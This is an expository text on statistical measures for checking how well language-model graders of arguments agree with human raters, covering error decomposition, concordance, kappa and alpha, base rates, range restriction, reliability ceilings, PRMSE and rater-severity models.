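The mean absolute errors of Graders 1, 2 and 3 are 0.47, 0.04 and 0.16. Grader 1, the best by order, is now the worst by a wide margin. The squared error shows why, because it splits into three parts:

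$$\text{MSE} = (\bar g-\bar h)^2 + (s_g-s_h)^2 + 2 s_g s_h (1-r).$$

For Grader 1, these parts are 0.221, 0.056 and 0.002. About 79% of its squared error comes from scoring too high on average, 20% from using too little of the scale, and less than 1% from imperfect correlation. Grader 2 has the same mean and spread as the human, so its whole error of 0.004 comes from imperfect correlation.

A grader that is too strict by a constant amount can correlate strongly with human scores (a high *r*) and still give scores far from them. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, therefore reports both correlations and absolute errors.

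Cooper and colleagues use absolute errors in the second of their two measures, giving half the weight to the overall score and the rest to the other rubric items. Strength and centrality enter only as a product, because raters often cannot tell whether a critique is strong but peripheral or central but weak. If the human rated a critique's clarity below 0.5, only the clarity and overall scores count, because someone who doesn't understand a critique cannot reliably rate its correctness.

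Their results show that a real grader can also match score levels better than another grader while ordering critiques worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, ordered critiques no better than chance, with a weighted pairwise ranking error of 0.174 against 0.173 for random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better, at 0.118. Yet Flash-Lite had a slightly lower absolute error, at 0.358 against 0.375. The margin is small, and the extra rubric items may explain part of this, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is the better choice for judging which critique is better.

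### Why squared error rewards hedging

Suppose that the human scores every critique either 0 or 1, and that a grader can tell which with 80% accuracy. If it answers 0 or 1, its squared error is 1 on a fifth of the critiques and 0 on the rest, which averages 0.20. If it answers 0.2 or 0.8 instead, its average is

$$0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16.$$

The grader has no more information about the critiques than before, but its result has improved. In general, if a critique has probability *p* of being a 1, an answer of *x* has an expected squared error of $p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2$, which is smallest at *x* = *p*. A grader with only 75% accuracy that answers 0.25 or 0.75 has an error of about 0.19, which is lower than that of the more accurate grader that answers 0 or 1.

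Hedging can be useful. If a score of 0.8 is the grader's best estimate under uncertainty, it is more informative than a confident 1. But the measure then reflects both the grader's ability to judge arguments and its habit of giving moderate scores, and for many uses only the ability matters. Absolute error reverses the incentive, because answering 0 or 1 still gives an error of 0.20, while answering 0.2 or 0.8 gives 0.32. A grader minimises its expected absolute error by giving the median of its distribution over possible scores. On a collection of mostly weak critiques, a grader that cannot tell them apart therefore does well by giving them all a low score.

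Both errors also depend on the score a grader gives a typical critique, which has little to do with reading arguments. A program that gives all five critiques 0.31, the human mean, has a squared error of 0.118, less than half of Grader 1's 0.279. If it gave them all 0.60, its error would be 0.203. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few frontier models had a lower squared error on their collection than a constant answer equal to the collection's average, a little over 0.3. A published error is therefore hard to interpret without the error of the best constant answer.

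### Coefficients that penalise shift and stretch

Lin's concordance coefficient combines the pattern and the level of the scores in one number:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{hg}}{s_h^2+s_g^2+(\bar h-\bar g)^2}.$$

It equals 1 only if every score matches exactly, so that the plotted points lie on the 45-degree line through the origin. *A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient* splits it into Pearson's *r* and an accuracy factor *C*, which *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* breaks down further into a scale shift and a location shift. In the notation used here,

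$$\rho_c = r\,C, \qquad C = \frac{2}{v+\frac{1}{v}+u^2}, \qquad v=\frac{s_h}{s_g}, \qquad u=\frac{\bar h-\bar g}{\sqrt{s_h s_g}}.$$

The term *v* + 1/*v* has its minimum value of 2 when the spreads are equal, and *u* is 0 when the means are equal. For Grader 1, *v* + 1/*v* is 3.5 and *u*² is 6.0, so *C* is 0.21, which reduces its *r* of 0.977 to a concordance of 0.21. Graders 2 and 3 give the same set of scores as the human in a different order, so *C* is 1 and their concordances equal their *r* values of 0.98 and 0.73.

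The intraclass correlation (ICC) starts from a different idea. It treats each score as a sum of the argument's true quality, a rater's general leniency and noise, and asks what share of the variance comes from quality. If $\sigma_q^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality, leniency and noise, its two common forms are

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}}=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}}=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

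A rater who always scores 0.3 too high lowers the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation but not the consistency form. With one human and one grader, the consistency form is $2s_{hg}/(s_h^2+s_g^2)$, which is Lin's formula without the difference in means. Unlike *r*, it falls when the two sets of scores differ in spread. The absolute-agreement form is close to Lin's coefficient when there are many arguments.

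Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise researchers to compute both the consistency and agreement forms of the ICC instead of choosing one in advance. If the consistency ICC is clearly higher, the raters differ in leniency, and both values should be reported. Grader 1 has a consistency ICC of 0.56 and an agreement ICC of 0.25, a gap that reflects its generous scoring.

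### Kappa and alpha

Some graders return labels, such as "strong" and "weak", instead of numbers. Raw agreement, the share of arguments that receive the same label from both sides, then looks like the obvious measure. But a human and a grader who labelled arguments without reading them would still agree on some. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the human and the grader kept their label frequencies but assigned labels independently. If the human calls 55% of arguments strong and the grader 40%, then $p_e$ = 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.49. An observed agreement of 0.75 then gives a kappa of 0.51.

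To apply kappa to scores, researchers first have to divide the scale into categories, and the result can depend heavily on where they divide it. If a critique counts as strong from 0.5 upwards, Grader 3 labels all five correctly and has a kappa of 1. If the cut is at 0.6, Grader 3 wrongly labels A as weak and B as strong, and its kappa falls to −0.25. This sensitivity is useful when the cut matters in practice. *BenGER* computes kappa at the pass mark of German law exams, because a high correlation does not guarantee agreement on who passes.

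Plain kappa treats a confusion of "excellent" with "good" as no better than one of "excellent" with "worthless". Weighted kappa gives each combination of levels *i* and *j* a penalty $w_{ij}$ and compares the observed penalties with the expected ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_{i+}\,p_{+j}},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of arguments that the human put at level *i* and the grader at level *j*, and $p_{i+}$ and $p_{+j}$ are the shares each put at those levels overall. Quadratic weights, $w_{ij}=(i-j)^2$, are a common choice. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses them for a grader's ordered score and compares the result with the same statistic between each pair of its five human annotators.

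Quadratic weights have a clear interpretation, although critics object that the weights are arbitrary and that results with different weights are not comparable. In *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021) write the quadratic kappa in terms of means, variances and covariance, which gives Lin's concordance coefficient. The two coefficients are therefore the same when the levels are evenly spaced.

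Krippendorff's alpha has the same structure:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores of the same argument, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the collection. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement: whether two scores match for unordered labels, a rank-based distance for ordered levels, or the squared difference for numerical scores. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, prefer alpha for model graders because it allows for any number of raters, missing scores and different kinds of scale.

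Alpha is lower than kappa when a grader's average differs from the human's, because alpha puts all scores into one pool. Two scores drawn from the pool often come from the same rater, so the gap between raters adds less to the expected disagreement than it does in kappa. Grader 1's squared-difference alpha is −0.04, so its scores are, on average, further from the human's than two random scores from the pool are from each other.

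In the table below, a shift adds the same amount to all of the grader's scores, and a stretch multiplies their distances from the mean by the same positive factor. Relabelling renames or renumbers the levels for both the human and the grader, for example by changing 1, 2, 3 to 1, 2, 10.

| Measure | Ignores a shift? | Ignores a stretch? | Ignores relabelling? | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
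| Pearson's *r* | Yes | Yes | No | 0.977 | 0.983 | 0.730 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | No | No | No | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | No | No | No | 0.279 | 0.004 | 0.064 |
| Lin's coefficient, quadratic kappa | No | No | No | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ICC, consistency | Yes | No | No | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | No | No | No | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
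| Cohen's kappa, cut at 0.5 | Only if no score crosses the cut | Only if no score crosses the cut | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared difference | No | No | No | −0.04 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

Grader 1 ranks first of the three on pairwise accuracy, a close second on *r*, and last on every other measure in the table.

### How much the choice matters in practice

The example exaggerates the differences, because Grader 1 is far more generous than the human. For two observers who rated a teacher on 35 items with four levels each, de Raadt and colleagues report a kappa of 0.61, a quadratic kappa of 0.77, a consistency ICC of 0.81 and an *r* of 0.83. Across their data, the quadratic kappa usually led to the same conclusion about reliability as the correlations. They also show that the quadratic kappa, the ICC and *r* stay close together when the raters' means and variances are similar.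 Human raters trained on the same scale may well meet that condition, but it is unsafe to assume that a language model will, because few models in Cooper and colleagues' test could beat a constant answer.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) tested 54 model graders that compared answers with a known correct answer. To show that correlation can miss a constant bias, they describe an imagined grader that always scores 0.3 too low and has an *r* of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. Of the real graders, 36 reached an *r* of 0.80, and 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa. The same five graders had the highest values on both measures, though. Graders have less room to apply their own standards when they use a three-level scale (0, 0.5 and 1) and a reference answer than when they score a philosophical critique in hundredths.

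*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) likewise found broadly similar patterns in *r*, kappa and alpha, but adds that these measures give little insight into why a grader and the humans disagree. Splitting the squared error into its three parts helps explain the disagreement and takes one more line of arithmetic.

### The dispute over base rates

Kappa depends on how common each label is as well as on how often the raters agree. The following table shows four invented sets of 100 arguments, each with 90% raw agreement. AC1 is an alternative to kappa. The last two columns give the agreement on each label separately.

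| Both strong / only human / only grader / both weak | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on "strong" | Agreement on "weak" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 / 5 / 5 / 45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 / 5 / 5 / 85 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0 / 10 / 0 / 90 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0 / 5 / 5 / 90 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.95 |

With raw agreement of 0.90 and balanced labels, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. When nine in ten arguments are weak, chance agreement rises to 0.82, and the same raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. Many statisticians call this a paradox. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues had three people classify 57 clinical trials by whether researchers had randomised individuals or communities. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues concluded that AC1 is always the safer choice.

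The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2008. His objection, as the chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* puts it, is that kappa's $p_e$ is a probability of agreement only if the two raters label independently of each other. Raters who mostly agree are not doing that, so subtracting the full $p_e$ removes agreement that had nothing to do with chance. For two labels, AC1 uses

$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

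instead, where π is the share of "strong" labels averaged over both raters. This never exceeds 0.5, and it falls as the labels become more lopsided, while kappa's rises.

Other researchers choose kappa because of how it treats lopsided labels. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses it because its researchers expected mostly negative labels. Haldar and Hockenmaier explain the reason with an example in which one label makes up 95% of the data. Two raters who assign labels at random with those frequencies would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. In the last row of the table, which is such a case, the human and the grader never agree that an argument is strong.

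For graders of arguments, kappa's defenders have the better case. The grader in the third row calls every argument weak, which it could do without reading any. Its AC1 is still 0.89, higher than that of the grader in the second row, which finds half of the strong arguments. AC1 would therefore badly mislead someone who wants help finding good critiques. Even the classification of trials is less paradoxical than it seems, because one of the three raters put all 57 trials in the same category. The three raters therefore never all agreed on an example of the other category, and the data contain very little evidence that they could recognise one.

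The critics are right that a kappa of 0.44 cannot be compared with a kappa of 0.80 from a collection with different base rates. The verbal labels that researchers attach to kappa values ("moderate", "substantial") make this worse, and they do not carry over to AC1 at all. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* suggests reporting agreement separately for each label. For "strong", this is

$$\frac{2a}{2a+b+c},$$

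where *a* is the number of arguments that both call strong, and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one of them does. In the second row it is 0.50 for "strong" and 0.94 for "weak", which tells a user more than either coefficient.

Kappa can be well below raw agreement even when no label dominates. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a dataset with 0.80 raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 to illustrate the effect of a dominant category. Those figures imply a chance agreement of 0.51, about what two equally common labels would produce.

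In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report larger gaps between raw agreement and kappa for 21 model graders on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers that humans have compared. The grader with the highest kappa matched the human choice in 85% of cases but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement would have to be 0.69 to produce that gap, far above the 0.33 expected from three balanced labels (first answer, second answer, tie). Much of the gap probably arises because the raw figure excludes comparisons that humans called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, rather than raising it as Norman and colleagues claim.

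### Restriction of range

The base-rate effect is one case of a wider problem. With two labels coded 0 and 1, and equal label frequencies on both sides, kappa equals

$$1-\frac{\text{MSE}}{2s_h^2}.$$

The squared error is 0.10 in both of the first two rows of the table above. The variance of the human labels is 0.25 when they are balanced but 0.09 when nine in ten are weak, which makes the same error larger relative to the variance.

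Correlations behave the same way. Suppose a grader's scores equal the human's plus random errors with a standard deviation of 0.20. Then

$$r=\frac{s_h}{\sqrt{s_h^2+0.20^2}}.$$

If the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.34, *r* is 0.86. On a collection with half that spread, *r* is 0.65, although the grader's errors are the same size. The intraclass correlation also falls, because it is defined as a share of variance. Absolute and squared error do not change.

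Grader 2's *r* of 0.983 depends entirely on A and B, the critiques it scores correctly. On C, D and E alone, its *r* is −1 because it reverses their order.

How researchers assemble a collection can therefore raise or lower every correlation measured on it. Adding obviously excellent and obviously worthless arguments widens the spread and makes all competent graders look better. Keeping only arguments that have passed some quality filter narrows it. If the grader's errors and the slope of its scores are the same in both collections, one can estimate what a correlation would be at a different spread:

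$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1+r^2(k^2-1)}},$$

where *k* is the new standard deviation of the human scores divided by the old one. With *r* = 0.65 and *k* = 2, this recovers the 0.86. The assumption often fails for arguments, because graders may find it much easier to recognise a worthless critique than to distinguish two good ones. Testing both graders on the same arguments is better than correcting.

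### Pooling scores from several positions

Correlations have another weakness when a collection covers several positions. Suppose a human and a grader score two critiques of each of two positions:

| | Human | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1, critique A | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Position 1, critique B | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Position 2, critique A | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Position 2, critique B | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Over all four critiques, *r* and Lin's coefficient are both 0.96, the mean absolute error is 0.1, and kappa with a cut at 0.5 is 1. Yet for each position, the grader scores the worse critique higher. Its high correlation comes entirely from correctly scoring critiques of the first position above critiques of the second.

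A grader could learn which positions tend to have good or bad critiques without following any of the arguments. One position may be a careless blog post that is easy to attack, while another may have only machine-written objections. Cooper and colleagues note that many positions in their collection have only bad critiques, so recognising those positions would be enough for a grader to achieve much of the pooled correlation.

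Pooling can also make a good grader look bad. Suppose the human gives the two critiques of each position 0.2 and 0.8, and the grader gives them 0.1 and 0.3 for the first position and 0.7 and 0.9 for the second. The grader orders both pairs correctly, but *r* over all four critiques is only 0.32, because its scores are lower than the human's for the first position and higher for the second.

A within-position correlation avoids both errors. Researchers subtract the position's average from each score, separately for the human and the grader, and then compute one *r* over all the differences. The result is −1 in the first example and 1 in the second. Computing *r* for each position and averaging the results works less well when positions have few critiques, because with only two, *r* is always 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. The within-position correlation does use less of the data, because positions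 with a single critique add nothing to it.

The pooled figure still matters, for example, to a moderator who applies one threshold to contributions on every topic. A score of 0.7 must then mean the same on each topic, and the within-position correlation can't show whether it does. Someone who picks the best critique of each essay can ignore the pooled figure.

### Recalibration before scoring

Cooper and colleagues suggest that for some purposes it may be necessary to recalibrate graders, so that their scores have a similar distribution to the human ones, before comparing their errors. The simplest method matches the mean and the spread:

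$$g_i' = \bar h + \frac{s_h}{s_g}\,(g_i-\bar g).$$

This turns Grader 1's scores into 0.85, 0.53, 0.21, 0.05 and −0.11. Lin's coefficient now equals *r*, because the differences in mean and spread that it also penalises are gone. Grader 1's mean absolute error drops from 0.47 to 0.06, or to 0.04 if one replaces the negative score with 0, which is as good as Grader 2.

Matching the spread can increase a poor grader's error. The squared error after matching is $2s_h^2(1-r)$, which is larger than the error from giving every critique the average human score whenever *r* is below 0.5. Linear regression avoids this by multiplying the stretch by *r*, which lowers the squared error to $s_h^2(1-r^2)$. However, the lower *r* is, the closer the new scores are to the average. Matching the spread is therefore better for estimating how many critiques exceed 0.8, while regression gives the best single estimate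 for each critique.

A third method replaces the grader's highest score with the human's highest, its second highest with the human's second highest, and so on. Grader 1 would then reproduce the human scores perfectly, but only because it already ranked the arguments perfectly. An absolute error calculated after this recalibration therefore measures only ranking agreement, though in score points.

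In all three methods, the researchers should fit the adjustment on some arguments and measure the error on others. Otherwise they test the grader against the same human scores they used to adjust it, and with only five critiques, most of the improvement could be an artefact. The recalibrated error also applies only when the grader's scores are recalibrated in use. If a moderator uses Grader 1's raw scores with a threshold of 0.6, critique E still passes.

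Recalibrating on the whole collection applies the same adjustment to every position, so it doesn't correct a grader that is strict about one position and lenient about another. Separate adjustments would need human scores for several critiques of each new position, which the grader was meant to replace.

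## Noise in the human scores and in the sample

Human raters make mistakes, and some are stricter than others, but the measures so far treat their scores as correct. Four experts gave the critique about being unfree to walk scores between 0.35 and 0.78, so a grader that gave it 0.50 would be too generous by one expert's score and too strict by the other three. The choice of critiques adds noise too, because a grader that does well on one set of 50 may do worse on another.

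### Reliability and the ceiling

Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of noisy scoring, treats a human score *h* as the sum of a true score *t* and an error *e*. The true score is the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give. It therefore depends on the kind of rater as well as on the argument. If the errors are random and unrelated to the true scores, the two variances add up. Like the intraclass correlation, the reliability of the human scores is a share of variance:

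$$R = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

Nobody can observe true scores. But two independent raters' scores have only the true score in common, so their correlation estimates *R*.

Noise in the reference scores lowers every grader's correlation with them. Charles Spearman's attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

$$r_{gh} = r_{gt}\sqrt{R}.$$

A perfect grader has a correlation of 1 with the true scores, so its correlation with the human scores is √*R*, the ceiling. Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates the grader's correlation with the true scores. Spearman's full formula also corrects for random error in the grader's scores. Validation should omit that correction, because anyone who uses the grader gets its random errors.

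Averaging *k* independent ratings divides the error variance by *k*, which gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}.$$

The table shows the effect for raters who each have a reliability of 0.5. The last column gives a perfect grader's pairwise accuracy, which is ½ + arcsin(√*R*)/π if true scores and errors are normally distributed.

| Raters averaged | Reliability | Ceiling for *r* | Ceiling for pairwise accuracy |
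|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

An accuracy of 0.75 could therefore be a perfect result if a single rater supplied the reference scores.

Raters may be noisier on some arguments than on others. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives a ceiling that allows for this by averaging the error variance over all items instead of assuming it is constant. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, also allows for uneven noise and shows how to check the estimated ceiling, whose square should match the correlation between the original ratings and a fresh set. If four raters have a ceiling of 0.89, the average of four new raters should correlate with the original four's average at about 0.80.

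Correcting for the ceiling can change how two results compare. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) tested graders against the average scores of three experts on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. The largest grader's correlation was 0.59 for relevance and 0.61 for factual consistency. The experts were much noisier on relevance, where the ceiling was 0.85, than on consistency, where it was 0.98. After correction, the correlations are 0.70 and 0.62, so the grader seems better at judging relevance.

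Restriction of range affects reliability as well as correlations. Suppose the true scores in a collection have a variance of 0.08, half of it between positions, and the errors have a variance of 0.02. Over the whole collection, the reliability is 0.80 and the ceiling is 0.89. Within positions, the true variance is only 0.04, so the reliability is 0.67 and the ceiling is 0.82. A within-position correlation should therefore be compared with the within-position ceiling. For the same reason, a published ceiling, such as the 0.85 estimated for expert-rated conceptual arguments, doesn't apply to other raters or another mix of arguments.

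### When a grader agrees better than a human rater does

A grader can agree with human raters more closely than the raters agree with each other. Two raters of reliability *R* correlate at *R*, because both add noise. A grader whose correlation with the true scores is *q* correlates with each rater at *q*√*R*, which is higher than *R* whenever *q* exceeds √*R*.

*Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) simulated 10,000 test responses with known true scores. In one group of raters, the average correlation between raters was 0.65, while one category of graders correlated with those raters at 0.74. These graders were in fact more accurate than a single rater, since their correlation with the true scores was 0.91, compared with about 0.81 for the rater.

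When the reference is an average, researchers have to exclude a rater's own scores from it before comparing that rater with the grader. If four raters each have a reliability of 0.5, any one of them correlates at 0.79 with the average of all four, but only at 0.61 with the average of the other three. A grader with a *q* of 0.8 correlates at 0.72 with the average of all four and at 0.69 with the average of three. This grader is better than any single rater, but it looks worse if researchers compare its 0.72 with the rater's inflated 0.79. The alternative annotator test, a procedure for deciding whether a grader may replace a human, also leaves out one rater at a time.

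A grader that beats a single rater is closer than that rater to the consensus of such raters, but the consensus may be wrong. If most raters would mistake a report of Aunt Dahlia's belief for an endorsement of it, the "true" score of the failing critique includes that mistake, and a grader that makes the same mistake will match the score better than one that doesn't.

Human–human agreement is also a poor baseline for comparing graders across collections. A grader with a *q* of 0.7 correlates at 0.35 with raters who correlate with each other at 0.25, and at 0.63 with raters who correlate with each other at 0.81. It looks better than human on the first collection and worse on the second, although its accuracy is the same on both. In the simulation by Loukina and colleagues, one grader's agreement with the raters exceeded human–human agreement by 0.05 to 0.30, depending on how noisy the raters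 were. When they assigned different raters to different graders, some nearly perfect graders ranked below mediocre ones by this measure.

### Estimating the error against true scores

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which researchers in educational testing developed, measures how well a grader predicts the true scores:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1-\frac{\text{MSE}(g,t)}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

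A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the grader does no better than giving every argument the average score. Although the true scores are unknown, both quantities in the formula can be estimated by subtracting the rater noise. With two ratings of every argument, the calculation has three steps:

1. Take half the average squared difference between the two ratings. This estimates the error variance of a single rating.
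2. Subtract half of that error variance from the variance of the two-rater averages. This estimates the variance of the true scores.
3. Subtract the same amount from the grader's mean squared error against the averages. This estimates its squared error against the true scores.

Suppose the average squared difference between two human scores of the same argument is 0.04. The error variance is then 0.02 for a single score and 0.01 for the average of two. If the averages have a variance of 0.09, the true scores have a variance of 0.08. If the grader's mean squared error against the averages is 0.034, its error against the true scores is 0.024, and its PRMSE is 1 − 0.024/0.08 = 0.70. Without the correction, the result would be 1 − 0.034/0.09 = 0.62.

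Loukina and colleagues evaluated one simulated grader against many pairs of raters. The uncorrected figure varied from 0.43 to 0.71 with the quality of the raters, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, near the correct value of 0.80.

PRMSE removes the raters' noise but still penalises a grader for scores that are too high or too spread out. The weakest graders in the simulation had a correlation of 0.71 with the true scores, yet their squared error was no lower than if they had given every argument the same score. PRMSE is therefore better suited to validating a grader that applies a threshold than one that picks the best argument.

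The method assumes that rater errors average zero and do not depend on the argument or its true score. Both assumptions are doubtful for conceptual arguments. For instance, Cooper and colleagues' raters were less precise in the middle of the scale than near its ends. Loukina and colleagues leave open how PRMSE behaves when some items are harder to score than others.

The method also needs a lot of data. They recommend at least 1,000 responses with two ratings each, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. With 100 such responses and noisy raters, some estimates reached about 1.6, above the intended maximum of 1. The 304 debate arguments that Wachsmuth and colleagues' experts scored would fall short, though having three ratings per argument helps. Casabianca and colleagues at ETS, a large American testing organisation, note that there is no widely accepted minimum value, so even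 a precise estimate doesn't settle whether a grader is good enough.

None of this is needed to rank graders on the same arguments against the same human scores. In the simulation, the ordinary measures ranked graders that shared a pair of raters in the correct order.

### Severe and lenient raters

Classical test theory counts every difference between raters as error, including differences in leniency. Differences in leniency don't weaken correlations if every rater scores every argument, but they add noise if different raters score different arguments, because an argument that happens to get severe raters looks worse than it is.

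The many-facet Rasch model estimates severity separately from quality. For an ordered scale, it sets

$$\log\frac{P(\text{level } k)}{P(\text{level } k-1)} = \theta_i - \lambda_j - \tau_k,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the quality of argument *i*, $\lambda_j$ is the severity of rater *j*, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to reach level *k*. If a rater is one unit more severe than average, their odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring levels are 0.37 times an average rater's. When a severe rater and a lenient one each give a different argument a 3, the model estimates that the severe rater's argument is better. It can do this only if the raters' assignments overlap enough to compare their severity. The basic version also assumes that a rater is equally severe on all arguments, so it misses a rater who is strict only with critiques of their own views.

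The Rasch model belongs to item response theory, a family of models that infer a hidden quality from observed scores. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applies another member of the family to seven graders of summaries, dialogues, chatbot answers and images:

$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_i-\beta_{pk})}}.$$

Here *p* is a version of the grader's prompt. The four versions were the original and three copies, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Each version has its own thresholds $\beta_{pk}$ and its own sharpness $\alpha_p$, which sets how strongly scores respond to quality. The researchers set two standards for a grader. The spread of estimated quality within each score level should vary by less than 10% across the versions, and at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality should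 reflect real differences between items. No grader met both standards on every criterion. For the fluency of summaries, the spread varied across the versions by 6% for GPT-4o but by 60% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

This is useful for finding graders whose scores shift with small changes of wording. But the study measures reliability as a grader's consistency with itself, and a grader can be consistently wrong. For image quality, the graders' reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, while their correlations with human ratings were close to zero. On the text tasks, the correlations were roughly 0.2 to 0.5. One of the study's measures of alignment with humans is also weak evidence, because it compares only the overall distributions of estimated quality. A grader could get a perfect result on it even if it gave the right set of scores to the wrong items.

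### Reliable raters who measure something else

Human panels can have the same problem. Experts and five crowdworkers rated the SummEval summaries, and Narayanan compared graders with both panels. Across the four quality dimensions, the largest grader's correlations were between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts, but between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

Noise in the crowd's scores can't explain the gap between the grader's scores and the crowd's. The crowd averages had a reliability of about 0.83, so a grader could correlate with them at up to 0.91, and each crowdworker correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four. A weak grader can't explain the gap either, since the experts' average predicted the crowd's no better than the grader did. A grader 64 times smaller correlated much less with the experts (0.13 on average, against 0.55) but about as well with the crowd as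 the larger one did.

Differences between the systems that wrote the summaries explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the expert panel's scores but only about 1% in the crowd panel's, no more than chance would produce. Differences between the source articles explained 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd's scores. An article corresponds to a position in a collection of arguments, so the crowd's scores resemble ratings that depend partly on the position and hardly at all on which model wrote the critique. Before using human scores to rank models, researchers can check whether the scores differ between models by more than chance.

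Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. The crowdworkers rated once and anonymously, while the experts had a second round in which they could see one another's scores, so expertise may not be the only difference. The result also comes from one collection of summaries. It still shows that correcting for noise cannot fix reference scores that measure the wrong quality, because the correction treats whatever the raters' scores have in common as the truth.

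### Error and legitimate disagreement

Averaging scores makes sense when raters differ by mistake, but if an argument deserves different scores from different standpoints, the average may not reflect any rater's view. For example, the critique about being unfree to walk has an average score of 0.63, which is far above one expert's score and below the other three.

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* recommends keeping individual ratings and building models that can represent several perspectives, because averages can erase valid minority views and such models should cope better when audiences change. Of the 103 datasets in the review, only 24 include individual ratings, and only 14 of those seemed suitable for this research.

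The review concedes that not all disagreement is subjective. Some disagreement disappears when raters compare their judgments, as it did for one critique in Cooper and colleagues' collection. Agreement among the SummEval experts (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71 once they could see their colleagues' scores. The experts may have noticed things they had missed, or they may simply have moved towards the majority. A change of score is better evidence of a corrected mistake if the rater can name the mistake, as anyone could with the first Dahlia critique.

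Discussion also makes the raters' remaining errors less independent, so the correlation between their scores overstates reliability and the ceiling estimated from it is too high. Collecting independent scores before the discussion and revised scores after it avoids this, and comparing the two sets shows how much the discussion changed. Individual ratings are worth keeping even if every argument has one correct score, because estimating reliability and comparing a grader with a left-out rater both require them.

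### When one rater would accept several labels

A single rater may also find both yes and no defensible when asked whether a critique is "strong", because the instructions don't define "strong" precisely. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, and show that it can make a worse grader look like the best one.

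Suppose every human rater finds both labels defensible for a critique but chooses "no" when allowed only one. One model grader also rates both labels as defensible but outputs "yes" when limited to one. A second grader rates only "no" as correct. The second grader matches the human labels perfectly, even though the first matches the raters' full judgment more closely. Forced labels are not enough to detect this, because if 60% of raters choose "no", some, all or none of them might also have accepted "yes".

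Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models on 11 rating tasks, asking each model for a single "forced" label and for every label it considered reasonable. The models differed widely in how they resolved doubtful cases. When rating the fluency of summaries, models that chose the negative label also considered the positive one reasonable between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. For toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by agreement with forced labels, but its decisions about which comments to filter out were 30% less consistent with human decisions than those of Mistral Small, which had ranked seventh. In the final version of the paper, which covers nine models, the largest such loss was 31%.

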